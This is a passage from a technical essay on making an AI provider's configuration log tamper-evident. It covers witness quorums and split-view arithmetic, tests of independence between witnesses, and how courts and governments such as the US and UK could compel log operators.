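The table uses the example rules from the earlier sections. Verifiers demand cosignatures from three of four witnesses, or inclusion proofs from two of four independent logs, and any two of three auditors can open an escrowed deposit. The table also assumes that no customer or journalist has saved an old checkpoint.

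| Arrangement | To rewrite history | To show a split view | To omit a change | To log a false or junk entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider alone | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Provider with outside witnesses | Three witnesses | Two witnesses | Nobody | Nobody |
| One outside company | The company | The company | Nobody | Nobody |
| Several independent operators | All four | Two of the four | Nobody | Nobody |
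| Regulator | The regulator | The regulator | Nobody | Nobody |
| Escrowed log | Depends on who keeps and witnesses it | Depends on who keeps and witnesses it | Nobody | Nobody at first, but two of the three auditors once they start opening deposits |

Rewriting the log's history takes more dishonest witnesses than creating a split view, because all four witnesses have normally already signed the old history. Honest witnesses will refuse to sign a replacement, so the three signatures it needs must all come from dishonest ones. In a split view, no witness has yet signed either version of the newest entry, so the provider can get honest signatures on both by sending one version to some honest witnesses and the other to the rest.

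With four log operators, the provider can submit a harmful routing rule to just two dishonest ones, who show it to customers and hide it from monitors. The other two operators never receive it. Changing an old entry is harder because all four logs hold a copy.

If an outside company or a regulator holds the log's only key, a provider needs to collude with only that one party to falsify the log, as Trail of Bits' finding 27 showed for Meta and Cloudflare. The key holder could also falsify the log alone, but the provider would hold signed proofs of the original entries and could expose the fraud.

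In the escrowed log, two honest auditors can always open a deposit without the third. Two corrupt auditors can report that a junk deposit matches its commitment, and the honest one cannot open it alone to check. Requiring all three to take part would let a single corrupt auditor block the check, though everyone would see the refusal.

### Omission needs only the provider

A provider can leave a change out of the log without anyone's help. Even many independent witnesses, all doing their job correctly, would still sign the incomplete log.

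*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for investigating harm by groups of AI agents and assumes that the suspects produce the record. It notes that tamper-evident logging "proves integrity, never completeness". In its design, recorders outside the agents' control number every event on each channel they watch, so a jump from event 41 to 43 reveals a deletion.

A provider could adapt this by having each serving machine number the configurations it loads, but the numbers help only if someone else controls the counter. Sardianos and colleagues concede that nobody can defeat a colluding recorder within a single organisation. The most one can do is make its record conflict with one that another organisation keeps. For example, a provider that rents its servers could have the cloud company count how often each machine loads new software. The two companies would then have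 to collude to hide such a change.

Only channels with a recorder are numbered, so an engineer who loosens a filter through an unrecorded emergency channel leaves no gap in the numbering. The design therefore also requires the deployer to publish, before the system starts, a signed list of the channels it records and the known ones it doesn't. An investigator can then distinguish evidence that nobody arranged to collect from evidence that has gone missing. An AI provider could easily publish such a list, and the provider would at least have to disclose that the emergency channel exists.

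Witnesses cannot detect false entries, for a related reason. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, distinguish tampering with a record after someone has committed to it from fabricating the record beforehand. Signed entries in a witnessed log make tampering detectable. In the paper's scheme, fabrication is detectable only when records are produced inside attested hardware or by verifiable computation. Even the best witnesses therefore help only with the first two columns of the table, so their number and independence matter only for those columns.

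### The arithmetic of a quorum

Suppose a verifier demands cosignatures from k out of n witnesses. In a split view, one set of k witnesses signs the customers' version and another set of k signs the monitors' version. Together the two sets can't contain more than n different witnesses, so some witnesses must belong to both:

```
members of both sets  =  k + k - (different witnesses)
                      ≥  2k - n
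```

An honest witness signs only one version, so any witness who signs both is dishonest. The provider needs at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses, and that number is enough if it can split the honest witnesses evenly between the two versions.

If three of five witnesses must sign, witnesses 1, 2 and 3 might sign one version of the log for customers while witnesses 3, 4 and 5 sign a different version for monitors. Only witness 3 has to cheat, by signing both. If k of n witnesses must sign, up to n − k can be offline without blocking a release.

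| Quorum rule | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Outages tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 of 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 2 |

One dishonest witness can defeat either a two-out-of-three or a three-out-of-five requirement, although the second sounds stricter. In every row, the number of dishonest witnesses needed for a split view plus twice the number of outages tolerated equals n. So with a fixed set of witnesses, tolerating one more outage means a split view needs two fewer dishonest witnesses.

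A dishonest witness can also do harm by refusing to sign, which has the same effect as an outage. To withstand f dishonest witnesses however they behave, a rule must tolerate f outages and take f + 1 dishonest witnesses to break. That gives n = (f + 1) + 2f, or 3f + 1. Syta and colleagues cite the same formula as a general result about systems whose members may lie, and they proposed making n very large. They calculated that with more than 3,000 witnesses, 1,000 could collude without getting a split view accepted.

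An AI provider won't find 3,000 witnesses, but it needs only four to tolerate one dishonest witness and seven to tolerate two. The example provider's three-out-of-four rule is the smallest that can tolerate one dishonest witness.

Sigsum's policy files show that adding a witness can make a policy weaker. An early policy for checking releases of the encryption program age, which Rudberg reproduces, named two witnesses and required both. A later test policy names the same two plus a third, and requires any two. According to a comment in the file, this should give "reasonable reliability", and it does, because one witness can now be offline. But it also reduces the number of dishonest witnesses needed for a split view from two to one. This doesn't matter for a test policy, but it would if a provider copied the rule into production.

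Some rules don't require any dishonest witness. If verifiers and monitors both accept three signatures out of ten, 2k − n is negative, so the two sets of signers need not overlap. Monitors therefore have to be stricter. If monitors require m signatures, the two sets share at least k + m − n witnesses. Valsorda's figure of eight guarantees one shared witness, since 3 + 8 − 10 = 1, so the provider still needs only one dishonest witness.

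A provider could use the same sum to choose signature thresholds that provide security without delaying releases. With five witnesses, verifiers might accept any three signatures while monitors expect all five within a day. The provider could then release a fix with two witnesses offline, but hiding an entry from the monitors for longer than a day would take three dishonest witnesses (3 + 5 − 5). However, a monitor has to raise an alarm whenever a signature is late, and ordinary outages will cause most of those alarms.

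The calculations also assume that each witness keeps a single record of what it has signed. For reliability, Valsorda suggests that an operator could run several copies of its witness and that verifiers could accept a signature from any of them. If the copies don't share their records, one can sign the customers' version of the log while another signs the monitors' version, without either breaking the rules. Valsorda therefore requires monitors to get all the cosignatures from at least eight of the ten operators. The staging witness run by Google's TrustFabric team has servers in several regions, but according to Transparency.dev they all use one database, which should prevent the problem.

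### The trace that a split view leaves

Suppose verifiers require five out of seven witnesses, and the provider has corrupted E, F and G. It shows one new entry to A and B and a different one to C and D:

```
           history that all seven have signed
                          |
            +-------------+-------------+
            |                           |
    customers' branch           monitors' branch
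     A B       E F G             C D       E F G
```

From then on, A and B will never sign the monitors' branch, and C and D will never sign the customers' branch. Each branch has exactly the five signatures it needs, so the provider has lost all the tolerance for outages that the five-out-of-seven rule gave it. If A goes offline, for example, the provider can't release anything to its customers.

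It also can't end the split cleanly. If it moves the customers back to the public branch, A and B will still refuse to sign, because that branch contradicts what they have already signed. A customer who kept a checkpoint will notice too.

A monitor can see part of this. If all seven witnesses used to sign and A and B suddenly stop, the monitor can ask them why. The provider may claim that A and B are offline, but if A is running and produces its latest checkpoint, the monitor has two histories, both signed with the provider's key and cosigned by E, F and G. Providers should pass on every cosignature they can collect, because a log server that stops collecting at the quorum will often leave out honest witnesses for innocent reasons, and the monitor can then learn nothing from a missing signature.

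Valsorda's keyserver shows why an operator shouldn't count its own witness. The keyserver requires signatures from two of three witnesses, so one dishonest witness is enough to create a split view. Geomys runs both the log and a witness, so it could do this alone. It would sign both branches and send one to Mullvad and the other to TrustFabric, the two outside witnesses, and each would honestly sign the branch it received. Users would be shown the branch signed by Mullvad, and monitors the one signed by TrustFabric. Nothing suggests that Geomys would do this, and the keyserver is a demonstration, but a provider that copied this setup could still cheat alone despite having outside witnesses. If monitors insisted on all three signatures, Geomys would need one accomplice.

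Someone who steals an honest witness's key can sign checkpoints in its name without its operator knowing. Transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* warns that misuse of a witness's key is much harder to detect than misuse of a log's key, because witnesses don't store a history of the checkpoints they have signed. Syta and colleagues had suggested in 2015 that witnesses publish what they sign. Witnesses of a configuration log could do this easily, since a year's checkpoints would take up only a few megabytes.

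### Seven witnesses under one owner

The arithmetic so far counts dishonest witnesses but doesn't account for how likely they are. Suppose each of seven witnesses has an independent 5% chance of being corrupt, meaning it would sign two histories for the provider. A five-out-of-seven rule fails if three or more are corrupt, which has a probability of about 0.4%. If one owner controls all seven and has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the probability of failure is 5%, about 13 times as high.

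Independence helps only under a rule that takes more than one dishonest witness to break. Suppose each witness has an unrelated 5% chance of being dishonest. One dishonest witness can break a rule requiring two out of three witnesses, or three out of five, so these rules fail 14% and 23% of the time. Both are worse than a single owner with a 5% risk, because each extra witness gives the provider another chance to find one that will cheat. A rule requiring three out of four takes two dishonest witnesses to break and fails 1.4% of the time.

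Partial ownership can do almost as much damage as full ownership. If one company controls three of the seven witnesses and the other four are independent, the five-out-of-seven rule fails about 5% of the time, because the provider needs only that company's three. If the company controls only two, the rule fails about 1.2% of the time. Based on the quorum formula, a sensible limit is for each owner to control fewer than 2k − n witnesses.

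Most real connections are looser than ownership. Reliability engineers handle them by splitting a component's risk of failure into an independent part and a part shared with the other components. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply this method to auditors, and it also works for witnesses. In the next table, each witness still has a 5% chance of being corrupt, but some of that risk comes from a common cause that corrupts all of them at once, such as a shared supplier. Both rules are of the 3f + 1 type.

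| Part of the risk that is shared | 5 of 7 fails | 9 of 13 fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.03% |
| A tenth | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Half | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

Adding six witnesses cuts the risk to less than a tenth of its previous level if the witnesses share none of their risk, but only by about a third if they share a tenth of it. In the second case, no number of further witnesses could bring the risk below 0.5%. Ghanem and Al-Bander prove the general version of this limit for auditors who share components with the system they audit. Adding more such auditors eventually stops helping, and one auditor without the shared components can be worth more than any number of auditors with them.

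They also use a formula from survey sampling for the effective number of independent opinions among n parties, where ρ is the correlation between any two:

```
effective number = n / (1 + (n - 1) × ρ)
```

When half the risk is shared, ρ is about 0.5, and seven witnesses are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. A thousand would be equivalent to about two.

The 5% and the shares are assumptions. No one has measured how often witnesses turn corrupt, and the rate would depend on what the provider offered them. The comparison between the rows is more reliable than any single figure. A provider with seven witnesses should prioritize removing a shared supplier over recruiting an eighth witness.

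### Sigsum's first production policy

The clearest real case of common control is Sigsum's first ready-made policy for production use, included in version 0.13.0 of its tools (Sigsum, 2025). The policy's three witnesses belong to Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis, which share a parent company and so, as Rudberg puts it, "are dependent in some ways". Sigsum's developers disclosed this themselves, and Rudberg expects that future policies will probably add witnesses that are more independent.

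The two logs in the policy belong to Glasklar Teknik and Mullvad, so the parent's companies run both the logs and all the witnesses that check them. Sigsum's threat model assumes that no more than a threshold of independent witnesses break the rules. The production policy meets that assumption if an intruder breaks into one of the companies or an employee at one of them acts maliciously, but not if the attacker controls the parent company, whatever quorum the policy sets.

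This was probably still a reasonable first step. Three production witnesses existed, and waiting for unrelated ones would have left users with only test witnesses. Sigsum's users also mostly want protection from someone who steals a software publisher's key, and who is unlikely to own Glasklar Teknik's parent company. An AI provider's customers want protection from the provider, which may have much more money and influence than a thief.

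The weakness will remain for anyone who keeps using the old policy name, because better witnesses will arrive under a new name and the old one will still refer to the three related witnesses.

### Tests of independence

*Modern Transparency Logs*, Valsorda's slides for a 2024 talk, describes witnesses as "reputational units", a term Transparency.dev also uses. The idea is that an operator stakes its reputation on each signature, so witnesses should be counted by the number of separate reputations that a discovered fraud would damage. By this measure, the 15 ArmoredWitness devices count as one, because only TrustFabric's reputation is behind them.

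Even when people require evidence from several independent logs, software can fail to enforce the requirement. In July 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026) described a flaw, since fixed, in a library for Sigstore, a free system for signing software. Users could set the library to require evidence from several logs in case one was compromised. But the library counted entries instead of log operators, so anyone who compromised one log could meet the requirement by forging several entries. Tests of a verifier for AI configurations should check that it counts many signatures from one operator as one.

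A reputational unit is a good basis for counting, but two units with different names can still fail together. Five questions about each pair of witnesses would expose most of the connections:

- **Owner:** Can one board or shareholder give orders to both? Sigsum's three production witnesses fail this test.
- **Funder:** Would both lose most of their income if one payer withdrew? If that payer is the provider they are watching, a witness that reports a split view may be putting itself out of business.
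- **Host:** Could one intruder reach both? Geomys runs its staging witness on the same machine as its production certificate logs. That is a reasonable economy for a test service, but a policy that counted the log and the witness as two separate checks would be wrong.
- **Software:** Do both run the same program? IPng Networks' Certificate Transparency page lists Google's OmniWitness as the software for its witnesses. IPng is a separate company, but a serious flaw in Google's code could affect it.
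- **Staff:** Can any one person use both signing keys or install updates on both machines? A contractor who looks after two small organisations' servers could connect them without either realising it.

Sachde points out that when a certificate log runs inside attested hardware, a program with a hidden backdoor could sign anything and still pass the hardware's attestation. Sachde recommends that one organisation write the software and another run the log. IPng, which runs Google's program, fits this advice, but Geomys runs its own code.

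Using different programs for different witnesses prevents fewer shared failures than one might hope. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than they would have by chance. People find the same things difficult, so separate teams implementing the same witness protocol could easily make the same mistake in the step where a witness must compare and save a checkpoint without interruption.

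Shared owners and funders deserve the most weight when judging whether witnesses are independent, because a provider that wants to cheat can ask a shared owner to collude. Shared software or machines usually fail by accident or through an outside attack, which is unlikely to happen just when the provider wants to cheat. Shared hosts matter more when the attacker is a government, since one order to a cloud company may reach several witnesses at once.

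### Grading independence from 0 to 3

Professional codes usually treat independence as a yes-or-no matter. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose to grade it for audits of AI agents, on three scales:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the audited system | What the evidence can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited party itself | The same model, tools and hosting | Nothing, because it is the system's own account |
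| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | The same tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different model version | Changes by the system, but not by the company that keeps the log |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party hires and pays | At most the cloud host | Changes after the record entered a witnessed log |
| 3 | An organisation that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI component and no data source | Fabrication before the record entered the log |

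The overall grade is the lowest of the three. In the paper's example, a regulator appoints an auditor, who uses the audited company's own AI model and relies on the company's self-reported logs. The audit gets 3, 0 and 0, so its overall grade is 0.

On the scale for control, Google's TrustFabric team would score 1 as the witness to a log of Google's models. Cloudflare scores 2 for its work on Meta's log because its contract is with Meta, and a regulator with inspection powers scores 3. The scale for shared components matters for the auditors of an escrowed log, who will be tempted to have an AI model read the prompts because there are 7,300 new entries a year. If they use the provider's model, it may miss the same things the provider's own checks missed.

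It is uncertain how much a lack of independence would reduce fault detection. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, an outside firm that used the audited company's model family and had witnessed logs caught and reported only 8.9% of missed faults in three of four categories. When the firm used a different vendor's model, a fixed rule-checking program and attested records, it caught 77% to 90%. But they chose the inputs themselves and state that the results are not measurements of any real system, so the figures show the direction of the effect but little about its size.

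They also concede problems with the single grade. It treats a 2 on one scale as equal to a 2 on another, and splitting one level into two would change grades even if the audit stayed the same. The scheme also assumes that the parties don't collude through channels it leaves out. A high grade therefore means that collusion would be difficult or unprofitable, but it can't show that nobody is colluding.

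The scheme needs one more change for witnesses, because it compares an auditor only with the party under audit, and a quorum also depends on how independent the witnesses are of one another. Sigsum's three production witnesses might each get a good grade against an AI company in another country, yet all three share a parent company. The provider should publish the answers to the five questions for every pair of witnesses (six pairs for four witnesses), because a single overall score would hide which witnesses are linked.

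### Evidence that could settle the question

An outsider can answer the questions about owners and funders from documents. Company registers usually identify a parent, and Ghanem and Al-Bander list contracts, payment records and conflict-of-interest declarations as evidence to check. Their rule for missing answers is "unknown is not independent", and they cap the grade for shared components at 1 if either side won't disclose them. The rule is strict, but it should apply to owners too, because under the example provider's three-out-of-four policy, two witnesses with a common controller are enough for a split view. If the consumer association won't name its main donor, a customer should treat it and the insurer as one witness until someone shows that the insurer isn't the donor.

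Anyone can measure signs that witnesses share hosts or software. Two witnesses that are each offline 1% of the time for unrelated reasons should be offline together for only about 53 minutes a year. If a monitor finds they were down together for 20 hours, they probably share a data centre, a supplier or an update schedule. One long outage could be a coincidence, so the monitor would need a year or two of records. Checking public internet addresses is a quicker way to identify a shared cloud host. Reproducible builds let outsiders compile the published source code and compare the result, which shows whether two witnesses run the same program.

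A drill can test whether witnesses refuse to sign conflicting checkpoints. With the witnesses' consent, someone could set up a test log, send two conflicting checkpoints to different witnesses, and then offer each witness the one it hasn't signed. Any witness that signs both has faulty software or is running copies that don't share records of what they have signed. A corrupt witness would still pass, since it would cheat only when the provider asked.

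Staff links and secret agreements are the hardest to rule out. Each operator can give an accountant a list of the people who can use its key, and the accountant can confirm that no name is on more than one list. For secret agreements, customers have to rely on catching the fraud itself. If every witness published and signed a daily list of the checkpoints it had cosigned, a dishonest witness would have to omit the checkpoints on the customers' branch to hide the fraud. Any customer who held a cosigned checkpoint that was missing from the list could prove that the witness had lied, without knowing who owned the witness.

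## Which governments can compel the operators

A government may be able to compel a witness even if that witness would refuse money from a provider. Suppose the police want to read one suspect's conversations with a chatbot and order the provider to serve that person a configuration that copies every message to the police. If the suspect's software accepts only logged configurations, the police also need valid proof that the altered configuration is in the log, preferably in a version of the log that nobody else sees.

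A government could order the provider, the log operators or the witnesses to do four things:

- hand over the contents behind the entries, such as a secret prompt
- keep quiet about an order, which is called a gag order
- sign a false history, or a secret one that only the suspect's software receives
- stop operating

The table lists who would have to obey each order for it to succeed, under the same example rules as before (three of four witnesses, two of four logs, and two of three auditors).

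| Arrangement | Hand over contents | Keep quiet | Sign a false or secret history | Stop operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider alone | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Provider with outside witnesses | Provider | Provider and every witness that notices | Provider and two witnesses | Provider, or two witnesses |
| One outside company | Provider | Provider and company | Provider and company | Provider or company |
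| Several independent operators | Provider | Provider and every operator that notices | Provider and two operators | Provider, or three operators |
| Regulator | Provider, or the regulator if it collects them | Provider and regulator | Provider and regulator | Provider or regulator |
| Escrowed log | Provider, or two auditors | Provider and any auditor who opens the entry | Depends on who keeps and witnesses it | Provider (two auditors could stop only the audits) |

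No arrangement protects the contents from a government with power over the provider, because the provider always has the originals. That government may not need a secret history. It can have the provider log the altered configuration in the usual way as "Minor reliability fixes", and monitors will see a hash like any other, though the entry would remain if a court later investigated. A secret history is useful when auditors would read the entry, or when a configuration for one person would stand out.

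### Whether a court can order a false signature

When Sigsum's designers assumed that an attacker might control a signer's key, they had in mind a 2016 court order against Apple. On 16 February that year, a US magistrate judge ordered Apple to write and sign a weakened version of the iPhone's operating system so that the FBI could get into a phone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. The judge relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue the orders they need to carry out their other decisions, such as search warrants.

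In its brief of 10 March, the US government (2016) applied a three-part test from a 1977 Supreme Court case about a telephone company. Under the test, a court considers how closely the company is connected to the matter, how heavy the burden would be, and whether the company's help is necessary. The government argued that Apple was closely connected because iPhones run only software that Apple has signed. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, which the government called a modest burden for such a rich company. The government also argued that Apple's help was necessary because nobody else could produce the signature.

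Under this test, a log operator would have a weaker case against being compelled than Apple. If every customer's software requires the operator's signature, the operator is both closely connected and necessary, and the burden is small because signing a second checkpoint takes less than a second. A witness in a large quorum would have a stronger case, because the government could ask another witness instead.

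Apple's supporters relied on the constitutional right to free speech. The digital rights group EFF filed a brief for 46 technologists, arguing that a digital signature communicates endorsement and that the government cannot force anyone to endorse something they reject. The US government replied that Apple's code was functional and that, even if it counted as speech, it had "no audience" because it would never leave the company.

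*Apple/FBI*, a CITP Blog post by the computer scientist Andrew Appel, quotes a more cautious view from the law professor Neil Richards. Richards doubted that all code deserves protection as speech, but thought that making Apple authenticate a false security update might be unlawful as "compelled false communication in a relationship of trust". He called the law on this question "underdeveloped".

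John Millington, a reader of Appel's post, objected that the signature would only make a machine accept the code, and that nobody would take it for Apple's opinion. He conceded that a forced signature certifying someone's encryption key would be more interesting, because people might use it to decide whom to trust. A checkpoint is closer to that case. It is a statement of the log's size and root hash, not a program, and a false one is meant to deceive whoever receives it. The government's "no audience" argument therefore seems weaker for a log than it was for the iPhone, though a court could still decide that a statement only software reads is not speech.

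The San Bernardino case didn't settle the matter. In its *Government's Status Report* (2016), the US Department of Justice told the court on 28 March that the government had got into the phone without Apple, and asked the court to cancel the order. The court did so, according to TechRadar's *It's over*. A judge in New York had refused a similar request a few weeks earlier, but that was one trial-level judge's ruling about a phone with an older version of the operating system.

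A government could also demand the signing key and do the signing itself. In a footnote to its brief, the US government said it hadn't asked for Apple's key because it thought Apple would find that "less palatable", and offered the idea as an alternative. It cited a 2014 appeals court decision that upheld penalties against an email provider, Lavabit, for failing to hand over an encryption key. That decision gives limited support for such a demand, because the court ruled mainly that Lavabit had raised its objections too late and didn't decide whether the demand was lawful.

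Hardware that prevents anyone from copying a key protects against theft but offers little protection against a court order. Ford (2016) points out in *Apple, FBI, and Software Transparency* that the government could leave the key where it is and order the company to use it.

### Gag orders and the UK's notice to Apple

The public heard about the San Bernardino order the day the judge issued it. Ford, a co-author of the witness cosigning proposal, considers such publicity a rare exception and expects governments to prefer secrecy. American law gives the government several ways to keep its demands secret. With a national security letter, for example, the FBI can demand certain customer records without a judge's approval and forbid the company to mention the letter. The company can challenge the gag in court, but a federal appeals court upheld the gag rules in 2017. These letters cover only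 records, so they couldn't compel a signature, but a judge who ordered a company to sign could seal the order.

British law can require a company to change a system in secret. *Investigatory Powers Act 2016, Section 253* (2016) lets a minister give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to help with surveillance warrants. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice. The notice can require the company to remove encryption it has applied, and a minister can give one to a company outside the United Kingdom.

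*Investigatory Powers Act 2016, Section 255* forbids a company that receives a notice, and its staff, from revealing the notice's existence without the minister's permission. If the notice concerns intercepting communications or obtaining data about them, the minister can go to court to make companies abroad comply with it and keep it secret. A notice lapses after two years unless the minister renews it or adds new requirements.

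In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received such a notice concerning Advanced Data Protection, an option that keeps the keys to most of a user's iCloud data on the user's own devices, so that Apple can't read it. Apple stopped offering the option to new British users that month. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* gives the later history. Press reports said the first notice applied worldwide and a second, reported in October 2025, covered only "British users". Apple's first legal challenge ended that month because circumstances had changed, and it reportedly began another in August 2026.

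For almost two years the UK government refused to confirm that any notice existed. On 19 November 2026 three judges ruled against it in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026). *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports their statement that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice". According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the judges inferred that the government had authorised briefings to newspapers about the notice, so confirming it would tell hostile actors little. They agreed that the notice's contents should stay secret for now. They haven't decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties are aiming for a hearing in the first half of 2027.

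At that hearing Apple will dispute whether the Act allows ministers to regulate the security features a company offers. Section 253 gives the government some support, because it lists obligations about the security of telecommunications services among those a notice may impose. If Apple loses, a minister might try to use a notice against the rule that a device accepts only logged software.

A configuration log would have recorded the withdrawal of Advanced Data Protection as a dated change for British users, but not the reason for it. Whether such an entry would reveal a secret notice is untested. An ordinary entry with a date, a region and a hash seems defensible, but labelling it "legal order" would plainly break the notice's secrecy requirement. Providers should use one format for every change and have their release systems log changes automatically, so that nobody has to decide, after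 an order arrives, whether to log the resulting change.

Witnesses may be harder for British ministers to compel than providers. Technical capability notices apply only to postal and telecommunications operators. The Act defines telecommunications broadly enough that a chatbot company might qualify, but a university that only signs checkpoints is a less obvious candidate. The Act also lets ministers give national security notices to telecommunications operators in the United Kingdom. Under *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions*, anything such a notice requires counts as lawful "for all purposes". A British operator that signed a false checkpoint to comply with a notice might therefore have a complete defence if a deceived customer sued it in the United Kingdom.

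### Where today's operators are

Ford proposed countering secret orders by using witnesses in different countries. A gag order can stop a company from talking, but it can't make a foreign witness sign a checkpoint that conflicts with an earlier one. Most organisations that run logs or witnesses today are in only a few countries.

| Country | Operators | What they run |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Google, Cloudflare, DigiCert, Let's Encrypt | Web certificate logs, Google's witnesses and Cloudflare's log for Meta |
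| United States and United Kingdom | Sectigo | Web certificate logs |
| Sweden | Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN, Tillitis | Sigsum's production witnesses and two of its logs |
| Switzerland | IPng Networks | Web certificate logs and trial witnesses |
| China | TrustAsia | Web certificate log |

The table omits Geomys, a small firm whose notice about its staging witness doesn't name a country.

In 2016 Ford warned that the US government could defeat Certificate Transparency by coercing one certificate authority and two log operators, since many of both were American. This still looks possible, because four of the eight organisations with certificate logs for 2027 are American and browsers usually require only two organisations to promise to log a certificate. Meta and Cloudflare, which could break WhatsApp's log by colluding, are also both American and so subject to the same courts.

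Sigsum's three production witnesses would be useful to an American provider because they are beyond the direct reach of American courts. But they are all in Sweden, so one government could order all three to stop.

A government may be able to compel an operator in another country through the company that supplies its software or hosting. Simon Josefsson's policy on the Sigsum mailing list relied on five ArmoredWitness devices. Because Google controls their software updates, a single American order to Google might affect all five, even if volunteers in different countries hold them. IPng's witnesses in Switzerland also run Google's software, but IPng decides when to install a new version. In 2024, a Let's Encrypt engineer inferred that TrustAsia's log ran on Amazon's cloud. If it still does, an American court could reach the Chinese company's log through Amazon.

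### Seven witnesses, three under one government

Suppose an American provider requires cosignatures from five of seven witnesses, and A, B and C are American. A court orders the provider to create a secret branch of its log for one suspect, and orders A, B and C to sign both branches:

```
suspect's branch    A B C  +  D E
public branch       A B C  +  F G
```

The provider sends only the suspect's branch to D and E, two honest witnesses abroad. Each branch has five signatures, so the suspect's software accepts the altered configuration and the public log continues as usual.

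The operation isn't completely secret, though. As in the earlier split view, the missing cosignatures can lead a monitor to D and E, who hold the evidence, and an American gag order doesn't bind them. To avoid leaving evidence abroad, the government would need power over five witnesses, who could sign the suspect's branch by themselves while all seven signed the public one.

Now suppose only A and B are American. The suspect's branch needs three honest witnesses to reach five signatures, which leaves too few for the public branch:

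```
suspect's branch    A B  +  C D E
public branch       A B  +  F G       (one short)
```

The court can deceive the suspect only by halting the public log, which prevents the provider from releasing anything to its other customers and stops monitors from receiving valid checkpoints.

| Order from one government | With power over three witnesses | With power over two witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a secret branch | Works, but leaves evidence with two witnesses abroad | Halts the public log |
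| Stop signing | Four remain, so the log halts | Five remain, so the log continues if all stay online |

A five-of-seven policy should therefore include no more than two witnesses from any country. The quorum formula gives the same limit for witnesses with a common owner. Under the three-of-four rule, the limit is one per country.

These limits assume that governments act separately. If one government controls two witnesses and an ally controls a third, together they have the three they need. Some governments already have formal arrangements to help each other. Since August 2026, for example, authorities in one EU country have been able to order a service provider in another to hand over electronic evidence directly. These orders cover data, not signatures, but a cautious AI provider would still avoid choosing three witnesses from countries that are close allies.

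A foreign government that controls three witnesses cannot create a secret branch of the log without the log's own signature. Sweden could order Sigsum's three witnesses to sign, but it would have to compel or hack an American provider to get the log's signed checkpoint. The main risk of secret signing therefore comes from the provider's own government, but any government that controls three of the seven witnesses could halt the log.

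### A European regulator with American secrets

A foreign government can't easily compel a regulator, because its courts have little power over another state's agencies. But if the regulator collects contents as well as hashes, a provider has to trust a foreign state with those contents.

The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission obtain confidential information from American companies. The Act applies to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based, and most foreign providers must appoint a representative in the EU. The Commission can demand documents and, if those aren't enough, evaluate the model, which can include access to its source code.

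Article 78 of the Act requires officials to request only the information that is strictly necessary, keep it secure, delete it when they no longer need it, and protect trade secrets and source code. They may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under a confidentiality agreement.

A European authority may hold an American provider's prompt while investigating a particular problem. Permanently collecting every prompt would be hard to reconcile with the rules on necessity and deletion, and would probably need a new law. A log of salted hashes fits the existing rules much better, because the Commission could ask for the contents of one entry and check them against the hash in the log.

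American law could still reach the contents if they were kept in Europe. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires communications and cloud companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, even if it is on a server abroad. In June 2025 an executive of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that the company couldn't guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French approval. A European regulator that uses an American cloud should therefore encrypt the deposits and keep the keys itself. This would mainly protect European and Asian AI providers, because an American court could order an American AI provider to produce its own copy.

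### One log per country

If several governments insist on hosting the log, a provider might have to keep a separate one in each country, with different contents. Apple's services already differ by country. A local company runs iCloud in mainland China and stores users' data there, and new users in Britain can't turn on Advanced Data Protection. In its 2016 brief, the US government cited reports that Apple had modified the iPhones it sold in China to support a wireless standard that the Chinese government required.

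Separate logs would make a split view hard to recognise. If the British log shows one filter and the Irish log another, the provider may have followed different laws or may be deceiving one of the regulators. A single log that includes the region in each entry avoids this problem:

```
entry 812    filter    region GB            hash 5ac1...
entry 813    filter    region all except GB hash 90fe...
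```

A verifier in Britain would accept only entries whose region includes Britain, but monitors everywhere would see both entries. The British government could then keep the reason for a change secret, but would need a secret branch to hide the change itself. Monitors should raise an alarm at any unusually narrow region. Ford similarly argues that a software version would attract suspicion if its maker had signed it but hardly anyone received it.

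Governments that still want their own logs could put each log's checkpoint into a shared international log every day. If a regulator later rewrote past entries in its national log, that log would no longer match a record held abroad.

### Punishing a witness abroad

A serious drawback of spreading operators across countries is that a victim's local court may have little power over some of them. Suppose a patient in California proves that a provider hid a harmful prompt with a split view and that two witnesses helped. If one witness has no staff or money in the United States, a California court may be unable to question it or collect damages from it. A corrupt operator could choose its country to avoid such lawsuits.

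Customers can impose part of the punishment without a court. Two conflicting checkpoints with the same witness's cosignature prove that the witness broke the rules or lost control of its key, and customers can remove that key from their trust policies the same day. Removal would ruin a company that depends on its reputation, but it might not deter one that has taken a large bribe, and it doesn't help the patient.

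A provider could require every witness to accept the authority of one country's courts. But if a witness opened an office or kept a large deposit there, that country's government would also have a way to enforce secret orders against it.

Arbitration looks better. The provider could make each witness sign a contract that lets customers claim damages before a private tribunal, which can award money but has no power to issue a surveillance or gag order. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries enforce such awards, usually without reconsidering the case. But a national court can refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with its country's public policy, and it might do so if its own government had ordered the false signature.

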